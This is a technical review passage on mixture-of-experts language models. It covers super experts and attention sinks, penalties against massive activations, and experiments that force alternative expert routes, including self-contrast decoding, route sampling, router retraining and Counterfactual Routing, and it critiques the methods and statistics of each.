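Two groups with no authors in common with the original paper have confirmed the experts' locations by running the detection rule themselves. Aleksandrov and colleagues found the same three experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ali and colleagues found the same two in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with a largest output of 1,432 compared with the original 1,424.

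The size of the damage is less certain. Ali and colleagues removed the two DeepSeek experts and, in a separate control, removed two random experts from the same layers instead. Average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests was 58.0% without the super experts and 66.8% in the control. That loss of 8.9 points is larger than the 6.0 points the model lost when they deleted half of all its experts but kept these two. It is much smaller than the 16-point fall that Su and colleagues reported. On MMLU alone, Ali and colleagues found a fall of 2.5 points, while Su and colleagues found one of 13.3 points.

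Part of the difference may come from the method. Su and colleagues skipped a super expert without replacing it, while Ali and colleagues let the router pick a substitute. The two groups also used different sets of tests. Nobody has run both kinds of removal on the same questions, so it is unclear how much a substitute helps.

Ali and colleagues also removed expert 54 by itself. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points, but perplexity rose only from 9.45 to 9.76, a 0.03-nat increase in average loss. Here too, judging experts by average loss would have missed an important one.

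Ali and colleagues found no super experts in OLMoE or Moonlight, which counts against Su and colleagues' claim that super experts are an inherent feature of MoE language models. In Moonlight, activations grow smoothly from layer to layer. Moonlight has the same expert layout as DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which does have super experts, so the layout can't be what produces them. The cause must lie in how the models were trained or in smaller design differences.

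OLMoE's hidden states are about 100 times smaller than DeepSeek-V2-Lite's, so a test for absolute size could never detect anything in OLMoE. Ali and colleagues therefore also tried a version of the rule that ignores scale, and it picked out expert 9 in layer 1. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that removing this expert's contribution to the router scores changed later routes far more than removing any other expert's. Yet removing the expert itself lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 points, within the margin of error. Only removing an expert can show that a model needs it, since an expert can pass a detection test or have a large effect on later routing without being needed.

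These results are consistent with the audit by Engmann and colleagues, in which no recorded statistic predicted which experts matter. They sampled layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but the super experts are in layers 3 and 4. Their method would probably have missed the effect even in those layers, because they zeroed an expert at one token and measured the loss at that same token, whereas removing a super expert at the first token harms later tokens.

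### A hidden skill or shared machinery?

Su and colleagues found the largest falls in mathematics, and they stress the effect on mathematical reasoning. These falls are much better explained by the super experts doing something the model needs for every subject than by their holding mathematical knowledge. The super experts respond most strongly to the first token whatever the text is about, and programming scores also fell to zero. The mathematics tests also require long written solutions, which are affected most when a model starts to repeat itself.

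The best evidence comes from a model with a different way of handling unneeded attention. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, each attention head has a learned number b that adds a term to the softmax, so that a token with score u_j gets the weight

$$p_j=\frac{e^{u_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_i e^{u_i}}$$

The weights on the tokens can now sum to less than one, so a head can in effect attend to nothing. Aleksandrov and colleagues found two super experts in this model, both numbered 5, in layers 6 and 17. The experts' outputs reach 43,008 and 54,272, far above anything in Qwen3. They run on more than a third of tokens, about three times as often as an average expert.

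Removing the super experts, however, has little effect on GPT-OSS-20B. On the comment task, it scored 0.63 with them and 0.66 without. In the same kind of test, Qwen3's score dropped from 0.47 to 0.33, the level of a model that never answers. In the GPT-OSS layers that can see the whole text, the first token's share of attention fell from 12.5% to 1.1% after the super experts were removed, and nearly half of the lost share went to the built-in sink.

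This fits the explanation well, since a model with a replacement for the attention sink can do without the experts that create the sink. But the evidence is a comparison between two models that differ in many ways, on one short classification task. In the adapted versions of GPT-OSS-20B, the largest fall was from 0.78 to 0.73, so the experts are not always irrelevant. The model also still produces a massive activation that seems unnecessary. The activation appears in layer 6 and vanishes in layer 17, which suggests that one of the two experts creates it and the other cancels it. Aleksandrov and colleagues conclude only that it is unnecessary for this task and this text.

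A second result shows the same separation inside Qwen3. Aleksandrov and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained prefixes for the comment task. Prefixes are extra learned vectors that every attention layer can attend to. With a prefix of 500 vectors, the super experts' largest outputs fell from several hundred to below 1, and both the massive activation and the sink disappeared. The model then scored 0.807 with its three super experts and 0.803 without them, so whatever it uses to recognise insults isn't stored in those experts.

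However, that prefix also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7 to 275. Two more prefixes, trained the same way from different random starting points, left all three super experts active. The experiment therefore shows that Qwen3 can do one task without super experts, but not that it works without them in general.

Su and colleagues also propose that super experts help a model recognise where sentences end, which would explain the endless repetition. They trained a sparse autoencoder on an early layer of Llama-3.2-1B and found that the features most closely tied to the large weights responded strongly to the end-of-text token. But such separators are often attention sinks, as the survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues notes, so the features may respond to sinks rather than endings. They also used a dense model and did not alter the features. Disrupted attention already accounts for the repetition,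 without assuming that super experts help the model recognise endings.

Unlike a dormant ability, super experts run on practically every prompt, so any benchmark exercises them. But an ordinary evaluation doesn't show how much the model depends on them, because this affects the score only when someone removes them.

### Models trained to avoid massive activations

If super experts exist mainly to create massive activations, training that prevents massive activations might prevent super experts too. Developers have a practical reason to try such training, because very large values can destabilise training and cause rounding errors.

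The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes one attempt to reduce massive activations in an MoE model from the Chinese company Meituan. The developers had noticed that these activations tend to accompany sudden jumps in the training loss, so they added a small penalty, called hidden z-loss, on extremely large entries in the hidden state. In a trial on a small model, a tiny penalty greatly reduced massive activations without making the training loss worse.

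*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) applies a penalty closer to the source, directly on the experts' outputs. In a preliminary run, the loss jumped while the outputs of the experts' down-projections, which Su and colleagues' detection rule measures, grew rapidly. Of the remedies the developers tried, a simpler activation function inside the experts kept the outputs stable but lowered benchmark scores, and a change to the normalisation and residual connections worked but slowed training by about 5%. They settled on the output penalty, and training remained stable.

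Their penalty is one-sided. It uses the log-sum-exp of the outputs, a smooth version of the maximum:

$$\operatorname{LSE}(y)=\ln\sum_j e^{y_j}$$

If 2,047 outputs are 0 and one is 100, the result is 100. If the last output is −100 instead, the result is 7.6, the same as if that output weren't there. The developers acknowledge that large negative values are not directly controlled. Massive activations can be negative as easily as positive, so an expert could in principle still create a large negative activation.

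Su and colleagues' detection rule counts experts only in layers where massive activations form, so by their definition a model without massive activations has no super experts. Such a model may still need somewhere to put unneeded attention, and a few experts may provide this through outputs too small for the rule to detect. A better test for LongCat-Flash than the detection rule alone would be to remove, one at a time, the experts that run on the first token in the early layers, then check both the attention on that token and the model's ability to write a long answer.

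## Forcing routes that the router did not choose

Forcing a model to use experts that its router did not choose tests whether the model could have done better with them. Early experiments of this kind used Mixtral 8x7B, which has only eight experts per layer, so it is easy to try them all.

### Mixtral's unchosen experts

The simplest approach is to run more experts at once. Shi and colleagues tested Mixtral with one to eight experts active in every layer, instead of the usual two. The table gives percentage scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions that require several steps of commonsense reasoning (StrategyQA), and two programming tests.

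| Active experts | GSM8K | StrategyQA | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2 | 64.9 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| 2 (normal) | 61.8 | 72.8 | 46.2 | 33.5 |
| 3 | 63.8 | 73.5 | 44.2 | 34.1 |
| 4 | 62.9 | 74.4 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| 6 | 59.1 | 73.2 | 44.0 | 29.9 |
| 8 | 57.7 | 72.2 | 42.4 | 31.7 |

Running three or four of Mixtral's experts per token instead of the usual two raised scores slightly on three of the tests, while running all eight lowered every score. The largest gain was six more problems solved out of the 164 in HumanEval. The lower scores with all eight don't necessarily mean the experts are bad at these tasks, since Mixtral's later layers weren't trained on mixtures of eight outputs.

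Shi and colleagues then used rank-k routing, so that only the k-th ranked expert ran in each layer. They fed Mixtral worked solutions to GSM8K problems and compared its next-token probabilities, q, with the normal ones, p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and D is zero when the two distributions are identical. The average D, in units of 10⁻⁵, was 0.17 for the top-ranked expert alone, 5.05 for the second-ranked, and 25.36 for the eighth. Values this small would mean that the predictions hardly changed, which is hard to believe when every layer runs its lowest-ranked expert. The software may have averaged over Mixtral's 32,000 vocabulary entries instead of summing over them, in which case the true divergences are about 0.05, 1.6 and 8.1 nats.

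The comparisons hold either way. The predictions of Mistral 7B, a separate dense model from the same company, had a divergence of 0.25 from Mixtral's, much lower than that of Mixtral's own second-ranked experts. The second-ranked experts' divergence was 31% above average on mathematical expressions and 33% below average on common function words. Shi and colleagues concluded that experts sometimes conflict, and looked for a way to use the disagreement.

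Their method, self-contrast, runs the model twice for each token and combines the two sets of token scores:

$$z(v)=(1+\beta)\,z_{\text{top-2}}(v)-\beta\,z_{\text{rank-}k}(v)$$

A token can be chosen only if the normal route makes it at least a tenth as probable as that route's most probable token. Suppose the normal route scores "=" at 2.2 and "+" at 2.0, and the weaker route scores them at 2.1 and 1.0. With β at 0.5, the combined scores are 2.25 for "=" and 2.5 for "+", so "+" overtakes "=" because its score falls more under the weaker route.

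Self-contrast with the second-ranked experts as the weaker route raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9% on GSM8K, from 72.8% to 76.3% on StrategyQA, from 46.2% to 48.8% on MBPP and from 33.5% to 41.5% on HumanEval. These gains use the best of five β values for each test, but tuning doesn't explain all of the improvement, because β = 0.3 raised all four scores. Self-contrast took 30% more time than ordinary generation. Gains on DeepSeekMoE were smaller, from 1.2 to 2.6 points.

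*Unchosen Experts Can Contribute Too* uses unchosen experts mainly as an example of what to avoid, because its method subtracts their scores. When Shi and colleagues used one random expert per layer as the weaker route, the best scores were 65.1%, 75.6%, 46.4% and 38.4%. This preserved well over half of the gain on every test except MBPP. Self-contrast therefore seems to need only a worse version of the same model, and its success is little evidence that particular unchosen experts hold useful knowledge.

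### Thirty-two alternatives for each token

In May 2026, Yoon and colleagues asked whether, for a given token, a different set of the same number of experts would have predicted the next token better than the set the router chose.

To score a route, they needed to know what the next token should be. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and kept one solution per problem that reached the correct answer. They counted each token of these solutions as the right one at its position. Then, at each position in the last layer:

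1. They took the 32 experts with the highest router scores.
2. They added random noise to the 32 scores and selected the eight highest. Repeating this 32 times gave 32 alternative routes.
3. They ran each route, with gate weights computed from the original scores, and recorded the probability of the actual next token.

The noise came from a Gumbel distribution. Adding this noise to the scores and taking the top k is equivalent to drawing k experts one at a time without repeats, each with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. The alternatives therefore tend to include experts that the router already scores highly. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k = 2, the two experts that the router would normally choose would be drawn 63% of the time.

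In Qwen3, high-scoring experts have more alternatives with similar scores. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* that the average router probability drops by more than 3.9 percentage points from the first rank to the fifth, then by less than 1.5 points from the fifth to the 32nd. They describe the second range as flat, but the average expert's probability is only 0.8%, so the fifth-ranked expert could still have several times the probability of the 32nd.

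Yoon and colleagues called a token confident if its average probability under the 32 alternatives was above 90%, ambiguous if it was between 50% and 90%, and fragile if it was 50% or less.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B, last layer | Share of tokens | Standard route is best | Probability, standard route | Probability, best route | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.2 |
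| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 11.0 |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 20.4 |

On fragile tokens, the standard route was the best of the 33 routes less than 1% of the time, and the best route raised the probability of the right token by half. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router chooses well on easy tokens but is uninformative on the hard ones that decide whether a solution succeeds. They attribute this to training, which never compares two routes on the same token.

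They repeated the test in earlier layers and in three other models. For fragile tokens, the results were:

| Model and layer | Share of tokens | Standard route is best | Standard route is in the top ten | Standard route | Best route | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, first | 7.4% | 4.1% | 40.5% | 36.9% | 48.3% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, middle | 8.5% | 2.9% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 49.8% | 12.8 |
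| Qwen3-30B-A3B, last | 6.9% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 20.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, last | 12.8% | 1.8% | 44.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, last | 11.9% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 42.6% | 67.5% | 24.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, last | 14.8% | 6.4% | 59.0% | 57.3% | 78.1% | 20.8 |

Qwen3's gap was also 19 to 21 points on two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, and on GPQA-Diamond's science questions, although each competition contributed only ten solutions. The gap grows with layer depth. Yoon and colleagues point out that a change in the last layer directly affects the prediction, with no later routing to correct it.

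### Choosing the winner with the answer in hand

The gap can't be negative, because the standard route is one of the 33 candidates. It is almost certain to be positive, because the experimenter picks the best route after seeing which token was right, while a router has to choose beforehand.

If the 33 routes were interchangeable, each would come first 3% of the time and be in the top ten 30% of the time. In Qwen3's last layer, the standard route comes first on only 0.8% of fragile tokens but is in the top ten on 36.7%. This is roughly what one would expect from a route made of the highest-scoring experts, because it is the most typical of the candidates and so should rarely rank at either extreme.

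"Uninformative" fairly describes that one layer, but not all four models. OLMoE's standard route ranks first about twice as often as chance would predict, and in the top ten 59% of the time. Its average probability on fragile tokens is 57.3%, while the alternatives average 50% or less by definition, so the router's choice is clearly better than a typical alternative. GPT-OSS-20B is also above chance on the top-ten measure. DeepSeek-V2-Lite is below chance on both measures, so its router is the most likely of the four to be choosing badly.

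Yoon and colleagues' formula rescales each route's gate weights to sum to one, which OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite don't normally do. If the code instead kept each model's own rule, routes with lower-scoring experts would also have smaller outputs. Either way, gate size could explain part of the gap for these two models.

The standard route can also give the actual next token a low probability without being wrong. Suppose "so" and "thus" would continue a proof equally well, and the standard route gives each 50%. Some alternative routes will favour "so" and others "thus". If the model happened to write "so", the best alternative might give it 70% and appear to improve on the router by 20 percentage points. The same route would have looked worse if the model had written "thus". Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the actual token was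 a matter of chance.

Another bias favours the router, because the model wrote these solutions itself using its standard routes. When text is sampled from a model's own distribution, no other distribution fixed in advance can give it a higher average log-probability. The standard route therefore starts with an advantage over any single alternative. Keeping only correct solutions weakens this advantage, and picking the best of 32 alternatives in hindsight can easily outweigh it.

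### How large a gap would noise produce?

The gap's concentration on fragile tokens may not mean that the router fails where it matters most. The published averages also fit a much simpler explanation, that changing the route multiplies every token's odds, p/(1 − p) for probability p, by a similar factor. In Qwen3's last layer, the best route multiplies the odds of a fragile token by 2.29. The same factor would raise the probability of ambiguous tokens from 77.9% to 89.0%, and the measured value is 88.9%. For confident tokens, it gives 99.8%, exactly as measured.

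| Model, last layer | Factor on fragile tokens | Ambiguous: predicted | Ambiguous: measured | Confident: predicted | Confident: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.29 | 89.0% | 88.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.73 | 84.5% | 85.9% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2.80 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 2.66 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The calculation is approximate because it treats every token in a group as having the group's average probability, but one factor per model accounts for nearly the whole pattern. The gap is small on confident tokens because a probability of 99.6% can hardly rise. The gap sizes are therefore not evidence that the router does worse on hard tokens.

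Random shifts could produce such a factor. The largest of 32 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the alternative routes are no better or worse than the standard route on average, but shift the log odds at random with a standard deviation of 0.40. The best of them would then multiply the odds by about 2.29, while a typical one would raise the odds by about half or lower them by about a third.

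Random shifts don't fully explain the results in Qwen3, where the standard route is the best of the 33 on more than half of confident tokens. Most alternatives must make the prediction slightly worse on those tokens, so the router's choice seems to suit them. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, the standard route is best on only 4.6% of confident tokens, which is close to chance.

A direct control would leave the route alone and add a random vector to the layer's output, with the same magnitude as the change that an alternative route causes. Repeating this 32 times and keeping the best result would show how large a gap selection alone can produce. Yoon and colleagues don't report such a test, and they don't try routes chosen without regard to the router's scores. Random routes are a practical control in the same model, since *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) compares its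 forced paths with random paths that get the same bias.

A recent dispute about dense models suggests that the control could matter a lot. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of copies of a model and added different random noise to each copy's weights. They scored the copies on a small set of examples and had the best 50 vote on new questions. Accuracy often rose by ten points or more. They concluded that large models are surrounded by "experts", nearby weight settings that do better on particular tasks.

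In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains from adding noise to the weights, then repeated the method without changing the weights. Each copy was the same frozen model with a fixed random number added to the final score of every vocabulary token. With 1,000 copies and the same selection and voting, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct went from 63.3% to 81.3% on MATH-500, compared with 74.7% for weight noise. Adding numbers to the output scores can't reveal abilities hidden in the weights, so varied answers, selection and voting were enough to produce a gain of this size.

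Dufour and colleagues don't claim that nothing useful lies near the original weights, and their language experiments use models with at most 7 billion parameters. Their result doesn't transfer directly to routes. But the route experiment is weaker than Gan and Isola's in one respect, because Yoon and colleagues choose and score each route on the same token, while Gan and Isola chose their copies on one set of questions and tested them on another.

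### Random routes in whole answers

If alternative routes mostly scatter the predictions, using them throughout an answer should make the model's answers more varied but no more accurate on average. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed roughly this in the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, in *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning*. They added noise to the model's router scores and measured how much its answers to the same prompt differed. The effect resembled raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely tokens more often. At the same level of variety, unrestricted routing noise often gave lower accuracy than raising the temperature did.

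Scrambling routes more thoroughly can greatly reduce accuracy. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) tested versions of OLMoE made by combining the weights of several models. Permuting the router's scores, so that each expert received another's score, lowered the models' accuracy on 256 multiple-choice science questions. Restoring the original routes recovered 27 to 33 points of accuracy when all 16 layers had been permuted, and 12 to 15 points when four had. With one layer permuted, the recovery was too small to detect reliably. The router's scores therefore clearly contain useful information, even if the order of its top 32 experts matters little on some tokens.

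Random routing can be useful if it keeps the router's strongest choices. Chen and colleagues always ran the five highest-scoring experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and drew the other three at random from ranks 6 to 32. On competition problems that the model usually solved, this lowered the success rate by 0.1 points, while sampling at a high temperature lowered it by 2.6. On 13 problems that the model had failed in all 32 attempts with ordinary sampling, random routing produced at least one correct answer for four problems, compared with one problem for high-temperature sampling.

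In their headline result, the share of GPQA-Diamond questions with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose from 85.4% to 91.9%. But these questions have four options, so random guessing would get at least one right answer in 32 attempts 99.99% of the time. More varied answers can therefore raise the score even if the reasoning gets no better.

Chen and colleagues also had a separate model pick the most promising of the 32 attempts without seeing the answer key. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 59.1% to 62.6%, a gain of seven questions out of 198, and the average gain over 20 combinations of model and test was 4.3 points. This is better evidence that alternative routes can lead to better answers, because the selection doesn't depend on knowing the answer. It isn't evidence that the router made a mistake on any particular token, since the benefit may come from having more varied answers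 to choose from.

*C3PO* (2025) addresses the same problem by adjusting the route for a new question using similar questions that the model has already answered correctly. It reports a large difference in accuracy between a model's default routes and "oracle" routes, the best ones for each question. That difference is the most that better routing could improve accuracy, and only the part that such a method recovers is available in practice.

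### Retraining one router

Yoon and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from adjusting only the last layer's router while freezing all the experts and every other router. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that router is a 128 by 2,048 matrix, about 0.0009% of the model's parameters. After the update, the model chooses its top eight experts in the usual way, without trying alternatives or seeing the answer.

They call the method Expert Preference Optimization (EPO). It uses about 2,200 correct solutions to MATH problems, which the model wrote itself, and looks only at tokens with a loss above 0.1 nats, or a probability below about 90%. For each of these, it samples alternative routes and finds the one with the lowest loss. If this beats the router's current choice, training raises the scores of experts that are only in the better route and lowers the scores of those only in the current one. Because the softmax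 denominators cancel, the training loss for a token simplifies to

$$\ell=-\Delta\,\ln\sigma\!\Bigl(\beta\Bigl[\sum_{i\in r^+}(s_i-s_i^0)-\sum_{i\in r^-}(s_i-s_i^0)\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here r⁺ is the better route, r⁻ is the current one, and Δ is the difference in loss between them. Expert i's score is s_i, and its score before the update is s_i⁰. The logistic function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is set to 0.1. Tokens with a larger Δ get more weight, and the terms for an expert that appears in both routes cancel out.

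Yoon and colleagues tested the updated models on 60 AIME and 30 HMMT problems. They generated 160 answers to each problem and estimated pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct. For a problem with c correct answers among n, this is

$$\text{pass@}K=1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}$$

With 8 correct answers out of 160, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 41%. In both Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, the updated router did slightly better for most values of K, and the 95% confidence bands didn't overlap over part of the range. Yoon and colleagues call the shifts small and present them as a check that better routing is possible, not as a way to improve models.

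The confidence bands are too narrow for a general claim because they reflect only the randomness in sampling 160 answers to these 90 problems. A different set of problems, or a second training run with a different random seed, could give a different result.

The update also lacks a control. It trained the router on correct solutions, which might help regardless of the routes it favoured. Ordinary next-token training of the same router on the same solutions would be a useful comparison, and so would EPO with a random alternative in place of the best one. If either did as well, the gain would not come from comparing routes. The result would still show that changing the last router can improve the model without changing its experts, which is the main point Yoon and colleagues set out to make.

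They also measured how the update changed Qwen3's predictions on text written by the original model and on text written by the updated one.

| | Original router, original text | Updated router, original text | Updated router, its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile tokens, share | 9.8% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Fragile tokens, standard route is best | 0.6% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Fragile tokens, standard-route probability | 37.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
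| Fragile tokens, best-route probability | 56.6% | 56.8% | 59.5% |
| Confident tokens, share | 73.2% | 74.5% | 75.8% |
| Confident tokens, standard route is best | 42.7% | 27.0% | 26.3% |

On the original text, the updated router picked the best route for fragile tokens more often, but its rate of 1.9% was still below chance, so the increase is weak evidence of improvement. The average probability it gave those tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, and the gap that the update was meant to close grew from 19.2 to 21.9 points.

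The two averages don't cover exactly the same tokens, because Yoon and colleagues regrouped the tokens after the update. If the easiest fragile tokens became ambiguous, the average for the rest would fall even if no token became less likely. But the fragile share shrank by only 0.2 percentage points. Even if every token that left the group had a probability of 100%, the average for the rest would have fallen only to 36.2%. So either the update made many fragile tokens less likely, or many tokens moved both into and out of the fragile group.

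Averaging over all three groups, weighted by their published shares, avoids this problem. The average probability of the actual next token was about 89.6% with the original router and 89.8% with the updated one. Choosing the best sampled route for every token in hindsight would have raised it to 93.6%. On this text, the update achieved roughly a twentieth of the improvement that the sampled routes appear to offer.

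That comparison is somewhat unfair to the update, because text written with the old router favours the old router. A router that only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix may also miss better routes that a more complex router could find. Still, what the router could learn in this experiment does not explain most of the 20-point gap. The better scores on AIME and HMMT suggest that some of the gap is real, and chance and hindsight could account for much of the rest.

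### Experts outside the top 32

The alternative routes also use only the 32 highest-ranked experts at each token, which excludes the other 96 in Qwen3, however useful they might be. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same limit excludes half of the routed experts. GPT-OSS-20B has only 32 experts per layer, so any of them can be chosen, but the Gumbel draws seldom pick one with a very low score.

This limit makes sense for the question Yoon and colleagues asked, since low-ranked experts would mostly produce bad routes and waste samples. But it means the experiment only tests whether the router orders its plausible candidates well. An expert that is useful for a token but ranked 90th by the router would never appear among the alternatives.

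The test also uses only solutions that the model itself generated with standard routes and that reached the right answer. It therefore excludes problems that the model got wrong, where an overlooked expert might make the most difference.

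## Giving more weight to experts that the router underrates

An overlooked expert would matter most if it held a fact that the model otherwise gets wrong. In April 2026, Hu and colleagues argued that overlooking such experts is a major cause of factual errors in MoE models. On their account, common text dominates training and load balancing evens out expert use, so the router learns to favour "generalist" experts that handle frequent patterns. The router then gives a low score to an expert that holds a rare fact, even on the question that needs it, and the model produces a plausible but false answer. They call an expert dormant if it matters on some inputs but gets a low router score on the current one.

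*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites evidence that experts in Qwen1.5-MoE specialise in particular kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces and countries' capitals. But the router doesn't necessarily underrate a specialised expert. Counterfactual Routing, a method that Hu and colleagues published in July 2026 at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, tries to identify underrated experts and raise their scores without retraining.

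### Counterfactual Routing, step by step

The first three steps happen once per model, using 1,000 tokens of general web text.

1. **Split the tokens.** Run the model normally and record the loss on each token. The 10% with the highest loss are "hard" tokens, which Hu and colleagues take to need rare knowledge. The 10% with the lowest loss are "easy" tokens, which they take to need only common syntax.
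2. **Score the layers.** Multiply one layer's output by 1.1 and measure the average rise in loss on hard tokens, S_l(hard), and on easy tokens, S_l(easy). The layer's score is the ratio of the two:

$$R_l=\frac{S_l(\text{hard})}{S_l(\text{easy})+10^{-6}}$$

3. **Score the experts.** Take every hard token for which the router selected expert e in layer l, and call this set T. On each of these tokens, disable the expert, share its gate weight among the others, and record how much the loss rises from its normal value ℓ. The average rise is the Counterfactual Expert Impact:

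$$\text{CEI}_{l,e}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\bigl(\ell^{(t)}_{-e}-\ell^{(t)}\bigr)$$

4. **Move the budget.** Divide the model's total number of active experts, K, among the layers in proportion to their scores:

$$k_l=\text{round}\Bigl(K\,\frac{R_l}{\sum_j R_j}\Bigr)$$

5. **Choose the experts.** Within each layer, rescale the impacts so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the result c_i. For each new token, add a tenth of it to the router's probability p_i, and run the k_l experts with the highest totals:

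$$\text{score}_i=p_i+0.1\,c_i$$

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, K is 48 × 8 = 384. A layer whose ratio is 1.5 times the average gets 12 experts per token, and one with half the average gets 4. The total stays about the same, so the method takes no more compute than ordinary routing.

The bonus in the last step can change which experts run. Suppose a layer has five experts and runs two of them:

| Expert | Router probability | Impact (nats) | Rescaled impact | Combined score |
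|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.415 |
| 2 | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.220 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.060 |

The router alone would choose experts 1 and 2. With the bonus, expert 4 rises from fourth place to second and runs instead of expert 2.

The layer score uses a ratio because a disturbance in an early layer passes through more later layers, which may amplify it. Hu and colleagues assume that this amplification is the same for hard and easy tokens, so it cancels, and that easy tokens depend equally little on every layer. Small departures from the second assumption can change the score a lot, because the loss on easy tokens is close to zero, which makes the denominator tiny. If disturbing either of two layers raises the hard-token loss by 0.05 nats, but raises the easy-token loss by 0.001 nats for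 the first layer and 0.002 for the second, the first layer gets twice as many experts because of a difference of 0.001 nats. Scaling up a layer can also lower the loss, and the formula would then give that layer a negative number of experts.

### How strong the bonus is

Hu and colleagues describe the bonus as a subtle guide that changes which experts are chosen only when the router is uncertain. In the five-expert example, the largest possible bonus is half the average router probability, but in Qwen3 it is about 13 times the average.

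Chen and colleagues measured an average gap of less than 0.015 between Qwen3's fifth- and 32nd-ranked experts, so the 32nd would typically overtake the fifth if its rescaled impact were only 0.15 higher. The expert with the highest impact in each layer gets the full 0.1 and probably runs on most tokens, whatever their topic.

Another problem is that the rescaling gives the top expert in every layer the same bonus, whether removing that expert raised the loss by 2 nats or by 0.002. It therefore changes a layer where no expert matters much as strongly as a layer where a few experts are vital.

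Each expert's bonus is also the same for every question. This conflicts with how Hu and colleagues explain their examples. When asked which relatives a person may not marry in California, Qwen3 wrongly named first cousins under normal routing and answered correctly under Counterfactual Routing. They write that the method detected a gap specific to the jurisdiction and activated the expert that encodes Californian family law. But the bonuses come from a fixed table computed on web text, and only the router's own probabilities depend on the question. They also did not test what information about California any of the newly selected experts encodes.

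### Results on three models

Hu and colleagues tested factual accuracy with six measures. Three come from TruthfulQA, whose questions many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model rates the single correct answer as most likely, and MC2 is the share of probability it gives to all the correct answers. The third measure scores the model's own written answers. Two more measures come from FACTOR, which tests whether a model rates a true continuation of a news or Wikipedia text as more likely than similar false ones. The last is TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model must answer in its own words.

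| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, standard routing | 48.0 | 38.1 | 33.6 |
| Average, random routing | 44.0 | 34.5 | 31.0 |
| Average, Counterfactual Routing | 50.0 | 43.6 | 35.5 |
| Change in TruthfulQA, MC1 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +2.3 |
| Change in TruthfulQA, MC2 | +1.5 | +11.7 | +1.6 |
| Change in TruthfulQA, written answers | +3.4 | +16.8 | +2.4 |
| Change in FACTOR, news | +2.5 | +1.8 | +1.1 |
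| Change in FACTOR, Wikipedia | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Change in TriviaQA | +1.2 | −0.4 | +3.7 |
| Change in GSM8K (not in the average) | +0.8 | −2.5 | −1.6 |

The headline result is an average gain of 3.1 points over the three models. Just over half of that comes from two results, DeepSeek's gains on MC2 and on written answers to TruthfulQA. The average gain over the other 16 results is 1.7 points, and DeepSeek's average gain falls from 5.4 points to 1.0 when those two are excluded.

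Hu and colleagues call the method safe for general abilities. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU and the science test ARC stayed within about a point of normal, but DeepSeek's accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell from 20.0% to 17.5%, a loss of one in eight correct answers.

The size of the gate weights might explain why only DeepSeek showed such large jumps. Unlike the other two models, DeepSeek doesn't rescale its gate weights to sum to one. If a layer's budget rises from six experts to ten, the routed experts' total output tends to grow relative to that of the shared experts. Hu and colleagues don't specify whether the bonus also counts towards the gate weights, but if it does, the output grows further. Running the method on DeepSeek with the total gate weight held at its normal value would test this explanation.

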